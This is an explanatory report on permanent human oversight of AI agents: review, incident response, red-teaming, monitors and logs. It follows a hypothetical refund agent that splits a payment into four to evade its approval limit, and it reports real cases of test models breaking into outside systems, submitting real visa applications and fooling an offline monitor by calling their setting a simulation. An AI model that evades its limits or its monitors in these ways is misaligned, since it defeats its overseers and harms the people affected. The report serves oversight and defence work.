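# Permanent human oversight of AI systems: review, incident response, red-teaming and public logs

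## What a permanent oversight function does

An AI oversight function is the permanent staff, tools and decision rights that an organisation uses to monitor and correct its AI systems. The staff review what the systems have done, step in when something goes wrong, and attack the systems to find weaknesses before anyone else does. They also keep records, some of which the organisation publishes. Developers of large AI models employ such staff, as do some companies that only use models they buy. Much of the current interest comes from the spread of AI agents, which take actions such as sending messages, changing records or moving money. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, an agent's mistake takes effect at once, without a person having to act on it.

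### One refund, from error to repair

In a hypothetical case, an online furniture shop runs an agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds. The agent may pay up to $200 without a clerk's approval. A customer writes that a $640 armchair arrived with a broken leg. The agent pays four refunds of $160, each under the limit, and closes the case. The customer may well have deserved the money, but the agent paid it without the human review that the limit was meant to ensure.

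The customer has no reason to complain, and the clerk sees nothing because no request for approval arrived. At the end of the month, someone in accounts might notice four payments against one order. The best chance of catching them sooner is a monitor, an automated system (often itself an AI model) that reads what agents do and flags some cases for attention. The monitor works from the transcript, the stored record of one session of a model, which includes its messages, its tool use and sometimes the reasoning it wrote out before acting. A log is any stored, time-ordered record of what a system or its operators did, so the transcript and the shop's payment ledger are both logs.

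Suppose the monitor flags the session and a reviewer opens it the next morning. She can see the problem but cannot switch anything off, so she has to escalate the concern to someone with the authority to act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running AI agents that write software, recommends finding the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect and naming its owner. If an organisation cannot name an owner, nobody is accountable for the verdict on an escalated concern. In the shop, the decision is whether to make the payment. Its owner might be the head of customer accounts, who can cut off the agent's access to the payment tool but let it keep answering questions.

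Next, an engineer has to find out why it happened. The agent's instructions may have stated the limit per payment when the shop meant per order, or last week's model update may have changed how the agent handles long instructions. These causes need different repairs, but in either case the engineer should search older transcripts for the same pattern, since the armchair case is unlikely to be the first.

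Then come the people to tell: managers, accounts, perhaps the company that supplied the model. The shop should not count on the supplier to bear the loss. Courts, regulators and insurers have been making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invented, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). How the duties divide is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute about a meeting of more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that need clarifying. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI.)

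### Four activities that feed one another

A permanent oversight function carries out four activities. Review is people examining an AI system's outputs or actions, before or after they take effect. Incident response is the organised work of detecting, assessing, stopping, repairing and learning from an incident. Red-teaming is authorised attempts to make a system or its safeguards fail, so that its owners find the weaknesses first. Some organisations also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find and report. The fourth activity, record-keeping and publication, is storing the logs and deciding who outside the organisation can see which parts of them.

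Each of these supplies material to the others. If the shop had tried to trick its own agent before launch, a tester might have found that it would refund the same order twice. The shop could then have set its monitor to flag any order with more than one refund. When the monitor flagged the armchair order, a reviewer would have confirmed the problem and opened an incident. The shop would then have turned the incident into a test that every later version of the agent has to pass. All of this depends on the shop keeping the transcripts.

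Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides an example of the last two steps. In July 2026 it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company turned the incidents into new pre-release tests and re-checked its monitors against them. New monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. Offline monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, missed the case that worried the company most. The reasoning in that transcript described the surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor's assessment reflected that description. Having a stored record of a real failure to run the monitor on let the company find this weakness more directly than it otherwise could have.

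Oversight can also fail because of mistakes by human reviewers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, but that human reviewers dismissed some of those flags as false alarms. The faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Control and oversight

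The shop's $200 limit and the reviewer's morning reading both protect its money, but in different ways. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the first kind of measure control and the second oversight. Control is operational and acts beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure. Oversight either works through policy and governance or comes after the event, and it usually detects failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to prevent the next one.

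Under this scheme, record-keeping, publication and written post-mortems of incidents belong to oversight. Red-teaming does too, although most of it happens before release. This doesn't quite fit the timing half of the definition, but it makes sense because a red team identifies a weakness, and somebody else must then build a control against it or set a monitor to watch for it. Review can be either control or oversight. A clerk who must approve a payment before it goes out exercises control, while a reviewer who reads about it the next day exercises oversight. Incident response includes both, since shutting the agent off is control, while escalating the case and working out the cause are oversight.

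Whether a person's role counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a human inspector at the end of an automated production line. The inspector is a control within the line if she is counted as part of it, but she oversees the line if she is counted separately. They think managers should make this choice openly and write it down, because it affects how they run the system.

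Oversight can prevent a failure only if it has a control to act through. A reviewer who finds the fault but can't get anyone to suspend the agent has prevented nothing. The armchair case shows the opposite weakness. Control depends on limits set in advance or on a person judging in real time, and the shop had set the wrong limit.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly. It counts halting or overriding a single output, which Manheim and Homewood would call control, as "real-time oversight". It adds a systemic layer, in which developers watch the system's behaviour in aggregate and retrain or redesign it, and a compliance layer, in which officers enforce laws and contracts. This broader usage suits permanent teams better, because a team with no power to stop anything would be of little use in an incident.

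Both papers warn about people whose oversight is nominal. Gaube and colleagues insist that an organisation has to deliberately assign people to oversight, train them and give them the means to intervene. Otherwise it creates an illusion of control, in which staff are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Manheim and Homewood describe the worker whose job is to approve what the computer has already decided. A clerk who clicks "approve" on several hundred refunds a day may be in that position.

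### What counts as an incident

A control incident is an event in which an AI agent, without being told to by anyone, takes significant actions that breach the limits its operator set. This definition follows *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), US federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which includes limits that the operator only implied. The four refunds can therefore qualify even if the agent followed its instructions to the letter, and the guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions as an example. It is less clear whether $640 is "significant". One such refund might not be, although a thousand surely would be.

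A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. If the payment system had rejected the second refund as a duplicate and the agent had then given up, the shop would have lost no more than the agent was allowed to pay, and it would have learned the same thing about its agent. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that near-misses deserve recording because investigators can learn from many of them what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

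In a control incident the AI system causes the trouble, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its data is the target. If thieves copy the shop's customer database, that is a cybersecurity incident, and the refund agent may have no part in it. The categories can overlap, because an agent acting on its own can break into someone else's system. A control incident can also happen without a cybersecurity incident, as in a case that Hoefer recounts. A model being tested at Anthropic was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and, in May and August 2026, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. No one had hacked the model, and the department, which processed none of the applications, said that nobody had compromised its systems.

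A person can also make the AI misbehave. A user may write a message to get round a model's rules (a jailbreak), or someone may hide instructions in material that the model will read (a prompt injection). The federal guidance treats actions that result from an adversary's prompt injection as instructed, so they do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. To the accounts department, such an attack could look identical to the armchair case, with four payments for one order. Only the transcript would show whether the customer had steered the agent into splitting the sum. A shop that mistakes its agent's own error for fraud will pursue customers and leave the agent unfixed.

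### How much a monitor catches

Recall and precision measure how well a monitor or reviewer performs. Recall is the share of real problems it catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for monitors that do well on both, missing little harmful behaviour and wrongly flagging little that is harmless.

Raising recall tends to lower precision, and precision falls further when problems are rare. Say the agent handles 10,000 refunds a week and breaches its limits in 20. A monitor that catches 18 of them has a recall of 90%. If it also flags 1% of the harmless refunds, it adds about 100 false alarms, so only 18 of roughly 118 flags are real breaches, a precision of about 15%.

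Somebody has to read those 118 transcripts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends choosing a monitor's sensitivity and then converting the resulting percentages into an expected number of cases for people to read, because the percentages alone are not a working policy. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), on the transfer of review work from people to AI, gives an extreme example in which an incident produces 5,000 flags and the staff can review about 50 agent sessions a week. Clearing the queue would take 100 weeks, during which the agents could keep acting and setting off more flags. The shop's reviewers would presumably go much faster because refund transcripts are short, but a sudden surge can create a backlog for any team of fixed size. *Handoff* therefore proposes measuring how long people take to review and fix a problem after a monitor has correctly flagged it.

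A monitor's recall is harder to measure than its precision. Reviewers can learn its precision from flagged cases alone, but they must also sample unflagged cases to find out what it missed. A monitor also can't catch problems in sessions it doesn't read. When no better measure is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. If the shop's monitor reads 80% of sessions and catches 90% of the problems in them, and staff fix half of those, the shop has dealt with 36% of its problems. The figure is crude, since it weighs a $5 error the same as a $5,000 one, but it does show when a very good monitor is reading too few sessions. The records themselves may also be incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recounts an incident involving OpenAI's internal models in which outside investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing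 from the transcripts.

### Why the team stays after release

A check before release tests one version of a model, with one set of tools, against the attacks known at the time. After release, the shop's supplier will update the model, and the shop will let the agent issue vouchers as well as refunds. New customers will phrase things in new ways, and fraudsters will share their methods with each other.

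Supervision can fail even when the software stays the same. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose designers assume that someone on board can take over when heavy rain blinds its sensors. If the operator starts using the car to transport children, that safeguard is gone. They conclude that operators must reassess their supervision whenever the use changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives similar advice for monitors, which need recalibrating after any material change to the agents, tools or workload. It adds that listing someone in an escalation table does not maintain their skills.

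Anthropic's experience supports the case for permanent oversight. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that disclosed in July. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It now has such a test, and expects that other gaps remain. By spring 2026 it was also producing training environments faster than its checking tools could vet them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During that time, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

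Not every chatbot needs a standing team. Manheim and Homewood accept that some uses, such as an AI text-adventure game, may need no oversight or control of their own. They also note that developers can easily call a product harmless without thinking about what it does. An agent that pays out money would not qualify for this exemption.

### Where the evidence comes from

Sources on whether such teams work include official guidance, experiments on people who check AI output, companies' accounts of their own incidents, and searches through old transcripts. Others include red-team trials, staffing records, legal reporting rules and a small number of released logs. A few outside reviews come from embedded evaluators, who have access to a company's systems and staff much like an employee's.

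Much of the best-documented material comes from testing and from AI developers' use of their own models, while customers' use is far less visible. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers only those two settings. The July incidents, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported, happened in cybersecurity trials before release. The models ran without the safeguards that ship with the public versions, on tasks that reward persistence in getting round obstacles. Anthropic judges the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. That inference is reasonable, but the company is assessing its own product.

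So a furniture shop cannot estimate its own risk from these reports. Its agent has an easier task and more safeguards, but probably fewer people watching it. A shortage of published incidents from shops may only mean that few shops look for them or publish what they find. The rate of incidents is unknown even inside the AI companies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor, so outsiders can count the incidents but do not know how much activity the companies searched to find them.

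## Written guidance: what a prepared organisation has in place

In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents might breach their limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), arranges them in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the practices followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems.

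The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI. A single generative model with software that gives it tools counts as an SI agent, so the furniture shop's refund agent does too.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, rather than for businesses like the shop. Hale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the agencies were thinking especially of unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. They say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that just deploy such agents.

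In its own announcement, the NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. It also describes a control incident more loosely, as an agent taking significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, whereas the joint definition requires only a significant breach of the operator's limits. If the "user" is the customer, the armchair case doesn't meet the NSA's description, because the customer wanted the money and got it. The joint definition is the better one for a shop to copy.

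Deployers have had their own guidance since 1 May 2026, when CISA (2026) and the NSA, with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. It recommends that a human approve high-impact actions and, as CyberScoop reported, that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. The shop followed this advice when it set the $200 limit, but the agent in effect made that decision itself when it split the payment.

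### What carries over from ordinary security work

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's written guidance on security incidents back to 1991. Nelson describes the original SP 800-61 of 2004 as help for organisations building a response function from nothing, whereas the current version, SP 800-61r3 of 2025, treats incident response as part of an organisation's whole security strategy.

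The 2012 edition set out a four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. SP 800-61r3 replaced this cycle with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The October practices group the first three under "prepare" and keep the other three. They also make reporting, which SP 800-61r3 handles mostly within "respond", a separate stage with three of the ten practices.

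The agencies cite these older documents in their advice, so readers can see which parts draw on them. Their first practice, on technical controls, has ten parts, and nine of them cite the framework or SP 800-61r3. A security engineer would recognise most of them, such as giving the agent only the access it needs, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building a quick way to cut it off. The one part without a citation is to give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and any restrictions, which security teams never had to do for software such as databases.

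Network limits designed to keep intruders out now also have to contain the agent, and the agencies advise building controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, and restrictions on communication between agents. Johnson's worry is that agents will leave notes for one another and collaborate in secret. The agencies also want developers to watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unmonitored. A shop that rents its model has no weights to protect, but if its refund agent writes notes in customer records, those notes could well carry bad behaviour into the agent's next session.

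Robert Saul, who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, takes a similar view. In a talk abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop, he calls the four-phase cycle proven but says each phase needs rethinking when attackers target a model or an autonomous agent. That still treats the agent as the victim. If the agent itself caused the incident, the usual first question, who broke in, may have no answer. NIST has since listed an update of SP 800-61 among its areas for future work, so the October document partly fills a gap.

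### Prepare

Much of the preparation means making decisions early. The agencies recommend a written control policy that sets out how to respond to defined scenarios, with software that enforces it automatically. They want both people and AI systems to test the controls before use, but allow AI systems to attack them only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

Under the second practice, which concerns staff, an organisation should set indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses. The agencies name two factors in severity: what the agent did and how far it affected systems inside or outside the organisation. They leave severity scores to future work, so every organisation has to write its own scale for now. Two companies may then rate the same event very differently, which will make their reports hard to compare.

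Organisations should also run drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. These need not be elaborate. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. For a harder test, the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asks in its readiness questions whether the team has rehearsed two or more severe incidents in the same week.

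A prepared organisation also has inbound channels through which affected outsiders can report an incident. In the shop, a complaint about the refund agent should go to a person through a channel that the agent can't read or close. The customer service address is unsuitable because the agent reads what arrives there.

The agencies also recommend partnering with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations for this work, and ask why the companies don't hire established security firms.

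Saul (2026) gives a more practical list in his workshop slides. He suggests that a team catalogue every account and access key the AI system uses, map where its data goes, and write down how it fails, including where a fault could pass for normal behaviour. The team would then draw one decision tree for containment, showing what it can isolate without breaking the business and the harm doing nothing could cause. Few organisations seem to have done this. In *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's view from Baker McKenzie, Hengesbaugh (2026) finds that many have a well-rehearsed plan for ransomware or data theft but few have updated it for AI. Hengesbaugh points them to an incident response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, which aligns its advice with SP 800-61r3 and separates the duties of AI providers from those of their customers.

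### Detect and respond

The third practice is to monitor for unexpected activity, and the fourth is to validate and secure the monitors. Validating a monitor means checking that it catches known bad cases, as Anthropic did with its July incidents. Securing it means at least ensuring that the agent cannot access the monitor or the records the monitor reads.

The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch and restrain other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their test environments because there was so much data. According to Johnson, security and AI experts favour a combination of people, technical controls and AI.

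Adding people does not reduce the volume, and an organisation would have to work out from its staffing records how many it needs. But some checks need neither a person nor a model. A rule in the shop's payment ledger, "hold any second refund on the same order", would have stopped the refunds in the armchair case after $160. The agent's explanation, however persuasive, would have made no difference, because the rule checks only order numbers.

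Under "respond", the agencies put collecting, retaining and analysing evidence ahead of mitigating and shutting down undesired activity. Following that order would be a mistake while money is leaving the account. It is better to copy logs continuously to a store that the agent cannot edit, so that the person who stops it need not pause to save anything. The SANS Institute asks whether an organisation could prove that nobody tampered with its records, or only say that it had found no sign of tampering. The store matters because the second answer isn't worth much when an agent can change files.

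The guidance also calls for shutdown policies, which determine when to take a model or test offline. Johnson reports that it recommends that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them of the risks. If an executive has to be briefed before anyone may stop an agent, the agent will keep running in the meantime. The same agencies also recommend mechanisms to block or terminate an agent's activity rapidly. The two recommendations are compatible only if the organisation separates the emergency stop from the longer pause, so that a reviewer can cut off one agent in a minute and the executive can decide afterwards whether the whole service stays closed.

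### Recover and report

The only recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. After an ordinary intrusion, a team removes the attacker's software and restores a clean copy of the system. That works less well when the agent itself was at fault, because a clean copy of the refund agent is the same agent that split the refund. The team first has to change something around the agent, such as its instructions, its permissions or the ledger rule.

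The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from an association of large AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which are easily confused. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that helps developers, researchers, governments and civil society learn together. A near-miss might never qualify for a report but still be worth sharing. The October practices create no legal deadlines, though other rules do.

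### The people the agent harms

Parnes (2026) objects in the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the federal approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask organisations to prepare channels through which third parties can contact them, and the eighth practice is coordination with affected parties. But both tasks fall to the organisation whose agent did the damage, which may carry them out late or not at all.

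Suppose the refund agent, while chasing a lost parcel, gets into a courier's booking system and cancels another retailer's collections. The courier holds the booking log, the shop holds the transcript, and the model's supplier may hold other records. The other retailer has none of these and no contract with the shop. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler raised this problem before the October practices appeared, when it wrote about three earlier disclosures. It described an actor working under someone's authority against a third party outside the chain of contracts, with the record spread among parties whose interests differ. An inbound channel helps the other retailer only if that retailer can find out whose agent was responsible.

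The objection has force, at least until victims have a right to the records. Meanwhile, they have to make some preparations themselves. The SANS Institute asks whether an organisation's plan covers a breach of its systems by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what it would owe its customers.

### Naming the overseers

The October practices concentrate on incidents and don't specify who should monitor the system on an ordinary day. Gaube and colleagues' oversight framework, published in May 2026, covers more of this. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, and includes a template for documenting who oversees what. The shop could fill in the template using the framework's layers of oversight. A duty reviewer would handle single cases in real time, an engineer would look at the agent's behaviour in aggregate,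 and someone in accounts would check compliance with the law and the supplier's contract. In the armchair case, the shop would have found that it had no real-time reviewer with the power to stop a payment.

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this advice law for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system in use, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 72 requires providers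 to collect and analyse performance data under a written plan for as long as the system is in use.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts, the date becomes 2 August 2028. An agent that refunds armchairs would almost certainly not count as high-risk, but the shop could still usefully adopt the word "authority" from Article 26.

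### A one-page plan for the refund agent

The shop could put most of this advice on one page. The thresholds below are only examples, and "unapproved" refunds are those that bypassed the limit.

| Level | What puts a case here | Whom the plan alerts | Who may stop the agent | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | The payment system blocks a refund that would have breached the limit | Duty reviewer, next working day | Duty reviewer | Duty reviewer |
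| Limited | The agent makes unapproved refunds below the "serious" thresholds | Duty reviewer within the hour; head of customer accounts the same day | Duty reviewer | Head of customer accounts, once an engineer has tested the repair |
| Serious | Unapproved refunds reach $5,000 in a day or 15 orders in a week; or the agent harms an outsider or alters its logs | Duty reviewer, engineer and head of customer accounts by phone, at any hour; managing director once they have the facts | Anyone the plan alerts | Managing director, after a written briefing on the cause and the remaining risk |

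Under this plan, the reviewer who first read the armchair transcript can stop the agent, which she couldn't do before. Stopping the agent takes less authority than restarting it, because a needless stop wastes some clerks' time, whereas a premature restart could repeat the incident.

The weekly threshold is meant to catch losses that build up too slowly to trigger the daily one. At the earlier rate of 20 breaches a week, of $640 each, the agent would pay out $12,800 a week without approval, but that is only about $1,800 a day, so a daily threshold of $5,000 would never trigger.

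The plan shouldn't require waking someone for every flag, either. The monitor raises about 100 false alarms a week, or about 14 a day, and people would soon stop answering the phone. The duty reviewer can read the flags during working hours. Overnight calls should depend on totals from the payment ledger, and second refunds can wait until morning.

Saul's decision tree helps the reviewer choose what to stop. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to make a refund by hand. With 10,000 refunds a week, shutting off the payment tool would create 500 hours of work a week, which is a lot to prevent 20 bad refunds. The better first step is to hold second refunds and let the rest through. If the agent finds another way round the limit, the reviewer suspends the payment tool. If the agent does something harmful without paying anyone, such as writing to outsiders, she shuts the agent off altogether.

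Restarting takes more care than it seems to. The agencies point out that agents are nondeterministic, so the same agent can handle the same complaint well one day and badly the next, and a single clean run proves little. If the fault appears in 20 refunds out of 10,000, an engineer who replays refunds at random needs about 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If good incident records show that all 20 failures were among the 200 refunds that exceeded the $200 limit, the engineer can replay only refunds of that kind and needs just 29 for the same chance.

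The shop needs two telephone numbers at the foot of the page. One is for the model's supplier, in case an update caused the trouble. The other is for outsiders who need to reach a person, and it should also appear on the shop's website.

### Recommended, but not yet tested

A plan like this follows what experts recommend, but the guidance doesn't show that their recommendations work. Experience gives the October practices some support. According to Johnson, security experts found that the test environments behind the summer's escapes lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. This makes the advice plausible, but showing that it works would also require checking how often agents still escaped at organisations that had these measures.

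The agencies acknowledge that this work is at an early stage. The May guidance for deployers says that existing security frameworks did not yet cover some of the risks of agents, and the October practices anticipate that new technical solutions will change the details. SP 800-61 has a longer record, but that record comes from attacks on computer systems, where defenders could assume that the software they ran was not devising its own actions.

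Both the May guidance and the EU's Act also depend on a human to approve, override or halt what the system does, and on the assumption that a suitably trained person will usually recognise a bad decision when they see one.

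## Studies of people who review AI output

Researchers have tested this assumption by planting errors in an AI system's work, or collecting real ones, and counting how many of the errors people notice. In most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 that measured this, people missed at least half. They caught more under some conditions, several of which are cheap for an organisation to arrange.

### How many errors people catch

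Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent to write the code. Each programmer received two correct solutions, two that visibly failed the automatic checks, and two that passed the checks but contained a defect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In the first round, they fixed 28% of the defects that the checks had missed. After being shown how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the second round, though practice may explain part of the gain.

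In one task the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time, but fixed the defect in the hardest task only 8% of the time.

In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, the participant did more than run the required check, but the extra work was often generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. Only 35 attempts produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. Of those who missed a defect, 79% rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

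Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with a much lower catch rate. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission before running most commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

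Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't risking their own work, so people may do better on their own machines. But real users approve 97% of such requests, which suggests they may not read them closely.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by an AI model. An assertion is a statement of what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally sure of their judgments of both kinds.

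Detection rates can also be low in real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. These low rates don't necessarily mean the person did badly, because agents caught many errors first by reading code and logs. The person also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards one type of structure, and the agents traced the drift to a bias in how they were collecting data.

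### Over-reliance, explanations and effort

People miss errors partly because the AI's answer changes their own. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's suggestions on questions where the model had low confidence and a second opinion should have been most useful. They adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Participants who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show this pattern.

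Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw advice, and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US Military Academy in 3.9%. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates with the 61%, but a shop could copy the procedure by having its reviewer judge a refund before seeing the monitor's verdict.

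Explanations help reviewers less than one might expect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people accept the AI's recommendations more often, whether or not they were right. Kaufman and Murali found no overall benefit from explanations. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they do reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task. For example, a reviewer can easily check "the order total was $640 and I have paid $640" against the ledger, but would find it harder to check a paragraph on why the customer deserved the money.

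In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve what reviewers see. They ran three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. One study compared several summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks were not balanced between the designs, so the gap is only suggestive. Many participants accepted a wrong answer because the process looked sensible, as the refund agent's process would have, at least until the second payment.

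The team then built a full interface around the list of requirements and tested it on new participants. Those who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds in the old interface. Overall accuracy changed little, from 73% to 77%. But participants who missed an error were more confident than in the old interface, at 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a seven-point scale. The new interface would have looked successful if the team had measured only speed and reviewers' satisfaction.

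For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had the extra work of entering the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong let more errors through. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The strongest predictor of performance was attitude to AI. Sceptical people caught more errors, and they were also more accurate overall, which is essential to check because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting every figure.

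The finding about corrections suggests separating the job of questioning an output from the job of writing the report on it. If the shop's reviewer has to write a report on every refund she questions, she has a reason to question fewer. She could instead press a button to flag the refund and leave the report to someone else.

Reviewers may not notice when AI assistance makes their work harder. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance raised the mental workload of people reading code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. They had to understand the code and also compare it with what the AI said about it. An organisation that gives its reviewers an AI summary of each transcript should therefore not assume that they can read more transcripts.

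Psychologists described much of this before language models existed. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. It also describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

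Researchers call this tendency automation bias. It can make people follow bad advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag (an error of omission). Most newer experiments on advice measure errors of commission. Errors of omission may be the bigger danger for a team that reviews only the transcripts a monitor flags, because nobody reads the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools but varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

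### Reviewers in their own jobs

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, and reviewed the results. They rarely watched it work, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. When they suspected trouble during a run, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long.

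The developers relied on four shortcuts when reviewing code. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on that developer's knowledge of the code.

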